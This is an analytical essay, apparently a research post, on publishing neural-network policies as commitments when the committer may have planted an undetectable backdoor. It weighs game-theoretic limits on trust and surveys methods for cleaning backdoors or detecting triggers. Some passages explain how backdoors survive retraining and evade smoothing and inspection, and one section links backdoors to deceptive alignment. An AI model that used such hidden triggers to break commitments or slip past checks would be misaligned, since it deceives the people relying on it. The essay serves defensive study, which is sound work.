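Let $q$ be the chance that a clause exists and fires. With the payoffs of the running example, the counterpart should enter only if

$$5(1-q)-10q\ge0,\quad\text{so}\quad q\le\tfrac13.$$

A counterpart that thinks a clause is 50% likely to exist, and 60% likely to fire if it does, faces a 30% risk of a broken deal, which is just low enough for it to enter. The highest risk it can accept depends on the stakes, and would be only 4.8% if it stood to lose 100 instead of 10 from a broken deal.

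Even if a clause certainly exists, $q$ can be small because the committer may be unable to deliver the trigger or may lose too much by using the clause. The committer can't deliver a trigger if the counterpart or a neutral party supplies the policy's inputs, if those inputs are too few or too coarse to hold one, or if something strips triggers out before they reach the policy. The counterpart should judge this carefully, because *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent may have secretly changed something in its environment before opening itself to inspection. A committer could have arranged beforehand for an apparently independent source to send the trigger. The committer also has no incentive to use the clause if it would lose more than 7 by breaking the deal, for example through a forfeited deposit or lost business.

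Now suppose that neither obstacle exists and that every committer can plant a clause without lowering its payoff. A clause then raises the committer's payoff from 5 to 12 if the counterpart enters and leaves it unchanged if the counterpart stays out. The committer therefore does better by planting a clause if there is any realistic chance of entry, and a counterpart that understands this stays out. Both get 0, as they would if the committer had published nothing and could choose freely after the counterpart entered.

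Imperfect inspection changes this less than one might expect. Let $e_0$ be the probability that the counterpart enters when the policy is clean, and $e_1$ the probability that it enters when there is a clause. The counterpart's whole procedure for deciding, including any inspection, is itself a feasible test, so $e_0-e_1$ can't exceed the best feasible advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}$. A committer has no reason to prefer a clause only if $5e_0\ge12e_1$. Together these give

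$$e_0\le\tfrac{12}{7}\,\mathrm{Adv}.$$

If the detector's advantage is negligible, the counterpart can almost never enter without making planting a backdoor the better choice. The three published detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tried on their image classifiers had an average advantage of 0.12. A counterpart using a detector with that advantage could enter at most about 21% of the time.

Slightly lowering the committer's payoff from planting a clause doesn't restore much trade either. If that payoff falls by 0.7 and inspection is useless, then in the only equilibrium the committer plants a clause a third of the time and the counterpart enters a tenth of the time. The payoff would have to fall by 7 before the counterpart could always enter safely.

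### The honest committer's loss

Some committers won't plant a clause, perhaps because they have scruples or don't know how. Suppose the counterpart knows what share of committers are honest but can't tell which ones, and all the others plant a clause and use it. The counterpart enters if at least two thirds are honest. At 70%, it expects to gain 0.5, an honest committer gets 5 and a dishonest one gets 12. At 60%, it would expect to lose 1, so it stays out and everyone gets 0. Each honest committer therefore loses the 5 it would have received if the others hadn't planted clauses.

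When 60% of committers are honest, a committer could pay the counterpart 1 in advance to take the risk. An honest committer would then keep 4, but a dishonest one would gladly pay too and keep 11, so the counterpart can't tell from the payment who is honest. The necessary payment rises as the honest share falls. When only a third are honest, it reaches 5, which is everything an honest committer stands to gain.

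In many settings honest parties can escape such a pool by proving they are honest. DiGiovanni and Clifton review the economics of "unraveling", in which parties with good information disclose it, others then take silence as a bad sign, and nearly everyone ends up disclosing. Unraveling can fail if disclosure is expensive, or if nobody knows whether a silent party was able to disclose. With undetectable clauses it fails because disclosure no longer rules out the bad possibilities, as verifiable disclosure does in these models. Even when a committer publishes clean weights, a feasible inspector can't rule out a backdoor. Pressure to disclose may still lead every committer to publish, since a refusal suggests that the policy breaks deals openly, but publication won't separate the honest from the dishonest.

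The counterpart can enter if it can identify an honest committer in some other way, such as from a long record of dealing fairly when it could have gained by cheating, but the assurance then comes from that record.

### Commitments that the other side can't see

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A firm can, for example, commit itself to a price war it would otherwise avoid by hiring a manager under a contract that rewards aggressive pricing. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether such a contract still works as a commitment if rivals can't see it. It doesn't if the parties know that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to do its job, and if the principal (the firm) and the agent (the manager) have the same preferences over income and effort. Under those conditions, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the principal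 had played the game itself.

A policy network is like Katz's agent, and its weights are like the contract. The comparison fits the escape clause best, because the clause remains unseen even though the weights are public. It fits the rest of the policy less well, because the counterpart can observe how the network behaves in ordinary situations.

Katz also showed that a hidden contract can commit a principal when those conditions fail, because terms the principal writes for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk with the agent, may also bind it. Similarly, a committer might have trained its policy for general use and find it too expensive to train another for one deal. This offers little reassurance against a backdoor, since the committer can add one without changing how the policy otherwise behaves.

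Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another exception. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5. The second player would accept $1, so the first offers $1. But suppose the second player visibly pays to hire a delegate under a secret contract. The first player may reason that nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts $1, infer that the contract rewards refusing low offers, and offer $5.

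In the running example, a committer could not show good faith in the same way by spending heavily to publish its policy, because heavy spending would suggest dishonesty. If the counterpart's trust is worth 5 to an honest committer and 12 to a dishonest one, both would pay 4 to obtain it, but only the dishonest one would pay 6.

#### Noisy observation

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a commitment that the other side sees with occasional errors. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

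| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so if they choose simultaneously, both play C and the leader gets 4. If the leader can commit to S and the follower sees this, the follower's best reply is S and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower receives a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it will treat a signal of C as a mistake and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6. So commitment to S is no longer an equilibrium, and in the only equilibrium without randomisation, both play C. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

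Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment. With 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time, by the formula that Huck and Müller (1998) give for an equivalent game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays it 49% of the time after a signal of C, which is just enough of a response to stop the leader from gaining by playing C. As the noise disappears, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove that, except for special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game can be approached in this way as the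 noise disappears.

People in a laboratory also behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. Huck and Müller had 20 pairs of students play a similar game for five rounds at each noise level, changing partners each time. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14.

The same kind of equilibrium exists in the running example if the inspector is accurate enough. Suppose the inspector is right 99% of the time, for clean and backdoored policies alike. The committer then plants a clause about 0.5% of the time. The counterpart always enters after a pass and enters 41% of the time after an alarm. Because clauses are so rare, an alarm is only weak evidence of one, and the counterpart is then indifferent between entering and staying out.

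This reply to Bagwell works only if the signal is informative. In Turocy's calculations, the equilibrium near full commitment exists only if the signal is right at least three quarters of the time (or at most one quarter, since the follower can reverse a signal that is usually wrong). In the running example, the inspector would have to be right at least 12 times in 17, or about 71% of the time. Against an undetectable clause, the inspector is right about 50% of the time, so the equilibrium does not exist. Even in the noisier experiment, the signal was right 90% of the time, so its results give no reason to expect trust at 50%.

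The leader in Bagwell's model also doesn't control the noise, but a committer planting an escape clause can choose how much the inspector will learn. It will prefer a construction that reveals as little as possible. The economic results are therefore more encouraging about crude or partly detectable backdoors than about undetectable ones.

The cost of inspection is a separate problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action leads to the same payoffs as if the action were invisible, although commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. In the running example, however, a modest inspection cost would do little harm if the inspection worked. If a perfect inspection existed and cost the counterpart 0.1, there would be an equilibrium in which the counterpart inspects 58% of the time and otherwise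 enters without inspecting, while the committer plants a clause 1% of the time.

### Promises and threats

A hidden escape clause hurts the counterpart when the policy is a promise, as it has been so far, but helps the counterpart when the policy is a threat. Suppose the committer demands a payment of 3 and publishes a policy that will punish the counterpart for refusing. Punishment costs the counterpart 10 and the committer 5. With an escape clause, the committer can back down after a refusal, so that neither loses anything. The counterpart should therefore refuse to pay if it thinks the chance that the committer will back down is above 70%.

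The committer's incentives also differ between promises and threats. If the counterpart trusts a promise, the committer can gain 7 by using the clause. If the counterpart yields to a threat, the committer gets 3 with or without the clause. So even if planting the clause is free, there is an equilibrium in which the committer doesn't plant it and the counterpart yields. This equilibrium is fragile, because any chance of refusal gives the committer a reason to plant the clause. Still, free, undetectable planting rules out trust in the promise, while the threat keeps some chance of working.

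Doubt about threats may seem welcome because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns, the ability to make credible commitments may also make extortion easier. For example, ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. That commitment is a promise rather than a threat, and a victim who suspects it has a hidden escape clause has less reason to pay.

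Doubting a threat is dangerous if the doubt is mistaken. A counterpart that thinks an escape clause is 80% likely expects to lose 2 by refusing and 3 by paying, so it refuses. If the policy has no such clause, the committer carries out the punishment, and the two sides lose 15 in total. A committer that really has bound itself to a threat would want to prove this, but faces the same difficulty as an honest promisor.

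### What the counterpart still learns

The counterpart can still test how the policy behaves when nobody supplies a trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues note that users can easily verify some simple properties of a trained model, although worst-case guarantees are hard to confirm. Average performance is one of these properties. If the counterpart draws 3,000 test deals from the range it expects to meet and the policy honours them all, it can be 95% confident that the policy breaks fewer than one ordinary deal in 1,000. This inference is valid whether or not the policy has an escape clause.

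Testing and reading the published file can reveal that a policy is incompetent, misunderstands the terms, or openly breaks deals. These failures may be more common than cryptographic backdoors, and the counterpart couldn't find them from a promise alone. The file also determines what the policy does with each input, so the committer can't change its mind later without giving the policy a trigger input.

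In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders whose available commitments are sets of actions. A disclosed policy that may contain an escape clause is a partial commitment in this sense. In the running example, a committer that can deliver a trigger has committed only to the set "honour or break", which excludes nothing. If it can't deliver one, the set contains only what the policy does without a trigger, which the counterpart can learn by testing.

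Disclosure is also reliable when the committer has no wish to depart from the published policy. If two cars approach an intersection and both owners want to avoid a collision, each car can consult the other's policy to learn whether the other will stop or go. Either policy might contain an escape clause, but neither owner would gain by using it.

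## Cleaning or retraining a policy without finding the backdoor

A counterpart that can't tell whether a policy contains a backdoor may still be able to disable one. It could alter every policy it receives to destroy any backdoor while leaving ordinary behaviour intact. In Or Zamir's comparison, this is like washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none.

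### Further training

The obvious thing to try is more gradient descent, in the hope that a modest number of steps will disrupt a planted mechanism. Gradient descent reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples.

A backdoor's signature check usually survives retraining because the training examples contain no valid signatures. The check outputs "no signature" on every example, and a tiny change to its weights doesn't change that output. The gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

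In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved something more general. Anyone can rewrite a network $N$ as a network $N'$ that gives the same answer to every input and that gradient descent doesn't change at all. The new network is about three times the size and has one more layer. It consists of three copies of $N$ side by side, followed by a node that takes a majority vote. If each copy outputs 0 or 1, the node outputs 1 when

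$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ge\tfrac32.$$

The gradient contains one number for each weight, measuring the effect of changing that weight alone. Changing a weight inside one copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Changing the final node's threshold slightly also has no effect, because the copies always agree and their votes sum to 0 or 3. So the whole gradient is zero, whatever the training examples, and gradient descent never changes the weights.

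The theorem covers only some kinds of retraining. Its proof changes one weight at a time, so it doesn't cover methods that make large changes to many weights at once, such as resetting a layer to random numbers or deleting a large share of the connections. It applies only to losses that depend on the weights solely through the network's outputs, which excludes the common penalty on large weights. It also requires each of the three identical copies inside the network to output exactly 0 or 1, but someone training the network could replace that hard cut-off with a gradual one. An inspector with the weights can also see the three copies and remove two of them.

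Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far the backdoors hidden in random weights can survive gradient descent. Retraining only the last layer of the Fourier-feature network doesn't remove the backdoor, since the key works with any last layer. But the backdoor seems easier to damage by changing the first layer. In the earlier example, where the key has length 20, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every first-layer weight typically shifts each feature's inner product with the key by about 0.4. The backdoor depends on those products being very close to half-integers, and by the formula for the features, only about 4% of the planted reversal remains. For an ordinary input of length 1, the same noise shifts each wave by only about 0.02 of a turn, so the network should behave almost as before. The key would lose its special effect, but outsiders could still find adversarial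 examples without it.

The collision backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues looks harder to remove. In a first layer with 10,000 inputs, noise of that size raises each row's product with the key from $10^{-28}$ to about 2. An unrelated vector of +1s and −1s would give about 100, so a policy that chooses among a few actions would probably still treat the two situations alike. To remove the backdoor, the counterpart would have to redraw the whole layer and retrain the rest.

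### Training afresh

If the counterpart has the training data and enough computing power, it can go further and train its own network from random starting weights that it draws itself, rather than reuse the committer's. Newly drawn Fourier features would almost certainly not fit the committer's old key. A newly drawn compressing layer would still have collision vectors, but nobody would know one. The two parties could also share control of the original training, which is a separate remedy.

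Training a new network takes little compute if only the last layer is trained, but for a large policy it takes as much as the original training. If the committer supplied the labels, they can still use them to backdoor the new network as easily as the old one.

A counterpart without labelled data could choose situations itself, record what the committer's policy does in each, and train a new network on those records. This defeats a signature backdoor because the counterpart can't produce a valid signature, so it almost certainly gets the same records, and therefore the same network, as it would from an honest policy. However, the new network may copy the policy's ordinary mistakes. If the counterpart tolerates errors in 1% of situations, the committer could make the policy break deals in the 1% where this benefits it most, and the new network could learn to do the same.

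### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes how the counterpart uses them. Instead of running the policy $h$ on the input $x$, it adds random noise to $x$ many times and averages the answers:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[h(x+t)\bigr].$$

If the answers lie between −1 and 1, about 1,060 noisy queries give this average to within 0.1 with 99% probability, however many numbers the input contains. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every policy, including a malicious one,

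$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With $\sigma=10$, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 0.25 can change the averaged answer by at most about 0.1. The parameter $\sigma$ therefore sets the radius within which the counterpart is safe.

A larger radius makes the policy less accurate. The theorem bounds the additional average error by $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the correct answer can change as the input changes. The bound also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Many commitments involve abrupt changes. If a single entry for "payment has arrived" moves the correct answer from −1 to 1, $L$ is at least 2. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, the bound is then at least 400, although no error can exceed 2. Smoothing might still work well in such a case. The counterpart can smooth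 the policy first and then measure its accuracy, because the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the correct answers.

The guarantee does not cover a trigger larger than the radius. The Fourier-feature key in the example moves the input a distance of 20, and noise on that scale would overwhelm an ordinary input of length 1. An unprotected signature is more fragile, because one wrong bit invalidates it. If noise flips each bit with probability 1%, a 2,048-bit signature survives about once in a billion attempts. The committer can use an error-correcting code that repeats every bit 11 times, with the hidden check taking a majority vote. The signature then survives more than 99.999% of the time, but the trigger grows to 22,528 bits. The committer must also sign something that the noise leaves unchanged, such as a rounded description of the deal. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that a planter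 can construct a backdoor to evade any radius the defender fixes in advance.

A committer can also defeat smoothing without a large trigger, by corrupting the policy's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen deal. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the 2024 paper on removing backdoors without detecting them, points out that this need not noticeably reduce the policy's overall accuracy. In 100 dimensions, halving a ball's radius leaves only $2^{-100}$ of its volume, so random test deals would almost never land in the smaller ball. If the noise stays inside the corrupted region, every noisy query returns the same wrong answer, so the smoothed policy is stable around the chosen deal and reliably breaks it.

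### Asking about random inputs instead

In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the policy at random points across the whole range of situations. A policy that is right on average is very probably right at any such point, whatever the committer has done near the input that matters. The method works only for functions whose answer at one input can be worked out from their answers at random inputs. Computer scientists have studied this property, called random self-reducibility, since the 1980s.

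The paper's introductory example is a program $P$ that should add and subtract modulo $n$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user draws a random number $u$ and evaluates

$$C(x,+,y)=P\bigl(P(x,+,u),+,P(y,-,u)\bigr).$$

Suppose $n=100$ and the user wants $37+85$, which is 22 modulo 100, but $P$ wrongly returns 99 when given this sum directly. With $u=58$, the program computes $37+58=95$ and $85-58=27$, and then $95+27=22$. With $u=91$, it gets 28 and 94, which also add up to 22. With $u=14$, it gets 51 and 71, but suppose $P$ wrongly returns 40 for their sum. Two of the three runs give 22, so the user accepts 22. If errors are independent, all three calls in a run succeed about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 runs is right about 99% of the time.

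This procedure relies on the errors being random. In every run above, the last call adds two numbers whose sum is 22. A malicious programmer could corrupt all 100 pairs with that sum, which are only 1% of all pairs, and every run would end in a wrong answer.

To correct planted errors, the user needs the method described earlier for linear functions, in which each query on its own is random. If $f(x,y)$ is the program's answer for $x+y$, the user draws two random numbers $r$ and $t$ and computes $f(x+r,\,y+t)-f(r,t)$, subtracting without the program's help. Even if a malicious programmer chose which 15% of pairs to corrupt, each run is wrong at most 30% of the time, and the majority answer from 101 runs is wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts.

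### When a policy counts as clean

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any way of choosing, for a malicious purpose, one of the many networks accurate enough for the counterpart to accept. Cleaning succeeds if this choice no longer makes any difference, a standard they call canonicalisation.

Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of situations together with their correct answers. For each $\mathcal D$, there must be an ideal distribution of policies, $\mathcal G_{\mathcal D}$, that doesn't depend on the committer's network. It could be, for example, the distribution that honest training would produce. Then, for every network with an error of at most $\varepsilon_0$, the cleaning procedure has to return a policy with an error of at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability, and the distribution $\mathcal G$ of its output has to satisfy

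$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal G,\mathcal G_{\mathcal D})\le\mathrm{negl}(s),$$

where $s$ is a security parameter that the counterpart can raise by doing more work. In this strongest version, someone with unlimited computing power would learn almost nothing from the cleaned policy about which acceptable network the committer had supplied. A planted clause can't survive, because its effect would depend on that choice.

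The definition requires the original network to be accurate on average, which the counterpart can check on random labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to have a known kind of structure. The counterpart generally has to trust this assumption, but it concerns the correct answers, not the committer's network.

### Cleaning the whole policy

A global mitigator returns a complete new policy. The one in the 2024 paper works on inputs made of $n$ yes/no facts, written as +1 and −1, and assumes that all combinations are equally likely. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of facts:

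$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of facts. The function is $\tau$-heavy if every coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size.

Suppose a policy sees 1,000 facts and should honour a deal if at least two of three particular facts are true. That rule is

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3,$$

so it has four non-zero coefficients and $\tau=\tfrac12$. The theorem requires the committer's network to be wrong on at most $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs, here about 0.17%. Errors on that scale can shift a coefficient by at most 0.0035, wherever the committer puts them.

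The counterpart first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all the large coefficients by querying the network, without checking all $2^{1000}$ products. It finds the same four products for any sufficiently accurate network, with or without a backdoor. The counterpart then discards the network, keeping only the list of products, and estimates the four coefficients from labelled examples. With about 1,800 examples, all four estimates are within 0.1 of the truth with 99.9% probability. Their combined error is then at most 0.4, too little to change the sign of the sum, so the cleaned policy follows the rule on every input.

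Cleaning saves more work when the rule is harder to learn. The theorem also covers decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, which reach an answer after at most that many yes/no questions, or about ten for 1,000 facts. The standard method for learning such rules from random examples takes on the order of $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, here about $10^{30}$, while cleaning takes polynomial time. But $\tau$ is then only about 0.002, so the theorem requires the committer's network to be wrong on at most about one input in 36 million. To be 95% confident of this, the counterpart would need to test the network on about 100 million labelled cases and find no errors.

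### Correcting one answer at a time

A local mitigator takes the situation at hand, $x^*$, and returns a corrected answer for that situation only, without producing a new policy. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one for policies that output a number, such as an amount to pay, when the correct number is close to a linear function of $n$ inputs. They assume that situations are uniformly distributed over a bounded region that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

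Adding a random shift to $x^*$, as in the modular example, could lead outside the region or to a place that the committer can predict from $x^*$. The mitigator instead draws a random point $x$ in the region and follows the straight line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the boundary. If that line has length $t$, it chooses a second point $x'$ on it at a distance $r'$ from $x^*$, with probability density

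$$q(r')=\frac{n\,(r')^{n-1}}{t^n}.$$

This density favours points far from $x^*$, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is far from any given point. It ensures that $x'$ is uniformly distributed over the region, just as $x$ is, so the network is probably right at both. Since a linear function forms a straight line along this path, the two answers determine its value at $x^*$. If $x$ is at distance $r$, the estimate is

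$$(1-\lambda)f(x)+\lambda f(x'),\qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{r-r'}.$$

For example, suppose the network gives 3.2 at distance 0.9 and 3.4 at distance 0.8. Then $\lambda=9$, and the estimate at $x^*$ is $-8\times3.2+9\times3.4=5$. The mitigator never queries $x^*$, so whatever the committer planted there doesn't affect the estimate. The mitigator repeats the procedure with new points, drops pairs that are too close together, and takes the median of the estimates, which a minority of corrupted answers can't move far.

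With $s=10$, this takes 3,200 pairs of points, and the chance that the result misses the correct linear value by more than the permitted error $\delta$ is below 0.02%. The guarantee holds for every $x^*$, including one the committer chose. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, while learning a linear function of 1,000 inputs from scratch takes on the order of 1,000.

However, extrapolating from two distant points magnifies small errors. If $f(x')$ in the example were wrong by 0.01, the estimate would be wrong by 0.09. The theorem therefore requires the network to be within $\delta/20n$ of the correct answer on at least 99% of inputs. For $n = 1{,}000$ and a permitted error of $\delta = 1$, that is 0.00005. The committer can still choose any error within the permitted range, and could make the policy underpay by almost $\delta$ every time.

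A refined version prevents this kind of systematic underpayment by using labelled examples to estimate and subtract the bias. Its average answer is exactly right if the noise in the labels is symmetric and not malicious. The paper also says that this version magnifies errors less when $n$ is large enough, but by the theorem's formula that improvement begins only above $10^{50}$ inputs.

The same approach works for polynomials of degree $k$, by fitting a curve through $k+1$ points on each line, but the network must be much more accurate. For a quadratic function of ten inputs, its typical error has to be about 41 million times smaller than the error the counterpart will accept. Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth of the form $n^{\Omega(k)}$ is unavoidable in a related setting, so a better algorithm couldn't remove the problem entirely.

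### When cleaning costs as much as learning

All these methods work because the correct answer at one input is related to the correct answers at others. Without such relationships, the committer's network helps a cleaner little more than a supply of labelled examples would. Suppose the right action in each of $2^{30}$ situations, about a billion, were an independent coin toss. A query about one situation would reveal nothing about any other, so a counterpart would have to look up half of them and guess the rest to be right 75% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues show that random labelled examples can replace the queries in this setting, though roughly twice as many are needed.

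Structure in the correct answers isn't always enough either. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that queries give no general advantage over random examples if the learner must succeed for every distribution of situations. This is one reason the positive results assume particular distributions, such as the uniform one.

Both limits apply to a counterpart that can only query the network. Reading the weights might help, but according to the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to obtain a similar negative result for defenders who can read them.

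### What cleaning does for a commitment

Undetectability keeps an inspector's accuracy close to 50%, but it doesn't limit how often cleaning works in the same way. Suppose every committer plants a clause and would use it. In the running example, the counterpart can accept a one-in-three risk of a broken deal, so it should enter if cleaning works at least two thirds of the time. It doesn't need to know who is honest. Committers may go on planting clauses because they lose nothing by it, but the clauses rarely work.

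These theorems measure accuracy against correct answers that the attacker doesn't control. For a loan classifier, those answers come from who actually repays. For a commitment, they have to come from the stated rule, and global cleaning needs someone other than the committer to say what the rule requires in each sampled situation. This is easy for "honour the deal if payment has arrived" and hard for "negotiate in good faith". The committer usually helps write the rule, so it could propose one with an exception. Cleaning would preserve the exception, but the counterpart could read it in the terms.

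The committer also has to run the cleaned policy, so the assumption that the published file runs unchanged must apply to the cleaned version, including any procedure wrapped around the original network. An honest committer has little reason to refuse, apart from the extra computation and a possible loss of accuracy. With the settings above, local cleaning of a linear rule takes thousands of queries per decision. A dishonest committer would also agree if the counterpart would otherwise stay out, since it gets 5 from an honoured deal and 0 from no deal.

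Local cleaning depends on random numbers that the committer can't predict. A committer that knew which points the mitigator would query could corrupt the network at those points without noticeably affecting its average accuracy. The counterpart or a neutral party should therefore supply the random numbers after the committer has fixed the network.

Global cleaning's general guarantee covers only average accuracy, so the cleaned policy may still be wrong in some situations. The committer didn't choose these situations, but it can search the cleaned policy for them afterwards, as anyone else can. This danger disappears in the example with three facts, because the cleaned policy is right everywhere.

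That example also shows why cleaning may be unnecessary. If the parties have agreed that two of three named facts are enough, they can write the rule as one line of code that the counterpart can read. They can do the same with a linear formula if they know the coefficients. Cleaning is more useful when the parties know what kind of rule is correct but not the rule itself. For instance, an insurer might promise to pay for the actual damage, which is roughly a linear function of 1,000 measurements whose coefficients nobody has worked out. Most policies that need a neural network don't have such a simple structure, so these theorems don't cover them. Even with such a policy, the promise may concern only one simple decision, such as whether to deliver once payment has arrived, and the parties can move that decision out of the network and into code that both can read.

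## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

If the correct answers lack the structure that cleaning needs, a counterpart can leave the network unchanged and check in each new situation whether the policy is about to depart from its usual behaviour. Christiano and colleagues worked out when this is possible.

### The game

Christiano and colleagues define a game between an attacker and a defender. It concerns a class of functions that answer 0 or 1 to every input, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The moves come in this order:

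1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
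4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has the function's full description, can look at its answers on random inputs, and must accept or reject the input.

The defender wins if it accepts the honest pair, if it rejects the backdoored pair, or if the attacker's $f^*$ breaks the rules. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. For a disclosed policy, $f$ is the policy without an escape clause, $f^*$ is the policy with one, and $x^*$ is the deal the committer wants to break.

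### Why the order matters

Suppose the inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and each function in the class returns 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. The attacker picks an $f$ that returns 1 only on some string $a$. The input $x^*$ is then drawn at random and almost certainly differs from $a$, so $f$ returns 0. The attacker needs a function that returns 1 on $x^*$, and the class contains only one. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1. An honest function returns 1 on a random input with probability $2^{-n}$, so this method almost never fails.

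If the attacker sees $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it can choose an original function that singles out $x^*$ and a backdoored version that singles out another random string. The backdoor then removes the exception at $x^*$. In both cases, the defender receives a function that singles out a random string, together with an unrelated random input, so no method can distinguish the two cases better than a coin toss, even with unlimited time.

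The attacker gains the same advantage if it can choose the trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, explains that the attacker would look for two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, so that either function could pass for the original.

### Predicting the honest answer

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "accept any price up to $p$" have VC dimension 1, because one such rule accepts a price of 10 and another rejects it, but none rejects 10 and accepts 20. ARC says the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights.

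If $d$ is the VC dimension, the highest confidence a defender can achieve is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The proof shows that some method wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and that no method can guarantee more than $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$ when these values are above one half. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the best method fails between about 0.05% and 1.5% of the time.

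The winning method predicts what the original function would output. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, here 200,000, and records the given function's outputs. It then uses only these records to predict the output for the input being checked. An algorithm from 1994 does this with an average error of at most 0.5% in this example. The sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the prediction usually reflects $f$ even when the defender has been given $f^*$.

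The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. With 2,000 votes, the defender rejects at most 1% of honest inputs and accepts at most about 2% of triggers. Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate but also be more likely to include answers the attacker has changed.

The 1994 algorithm takes exponential time, and large networks require enormous samples. With a billion weights and $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$, the failure rate is again guaranteed to be at most about 1.5%, but each vote needs 200 billion samples. ARC notes that these bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, so the defender may need far fewer in practice.

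Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that needs only one prediction. The defender draws a random function $h$ from the class, favouring functions that rarely disagree with the one it received, and rejects the input if $h$ gives a different answer. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor. In practice, the defender might approximate this method by adding random noise to the network's weights instead of training a new network from scratch.

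### What a fast defender can do

A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can find a probably approximately correct function from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Such an algorithm can replace the slow predictor, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable for small enough $\varepsilon$. The counterpart could train the voting models in advance and only have to run them when a deal arrives.

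Defence can be possible even when learning isn't. This is true of a class of random functions, each with one exception listed separately in its description. Nobody can learn such a function from a feasible number of examples, but a defender can read the description and check whether a given input is the exception.

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A tree's yes/no questions lead to a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the different questions on the path an input takes. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input whose path has 17 or more different questions. Each leaf that deep receives at most $2^{-17}$ of all inputs, so the defender rejects fewer than 1% of honest inputs.

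Let $\varepsilon$ be below $10^{-10}$, and suppose the original tree makes at most 16 queries on the trigger. Any input that matches the trigger on every query in both trees also gets a changed answer. To keep such inputs rare enough for this $\varepsilon$, the backdoored tree must make at least 18 queries on the trigger, and this higher count reveals it. Counting the queries takes one evaluation of the tree and no samples.

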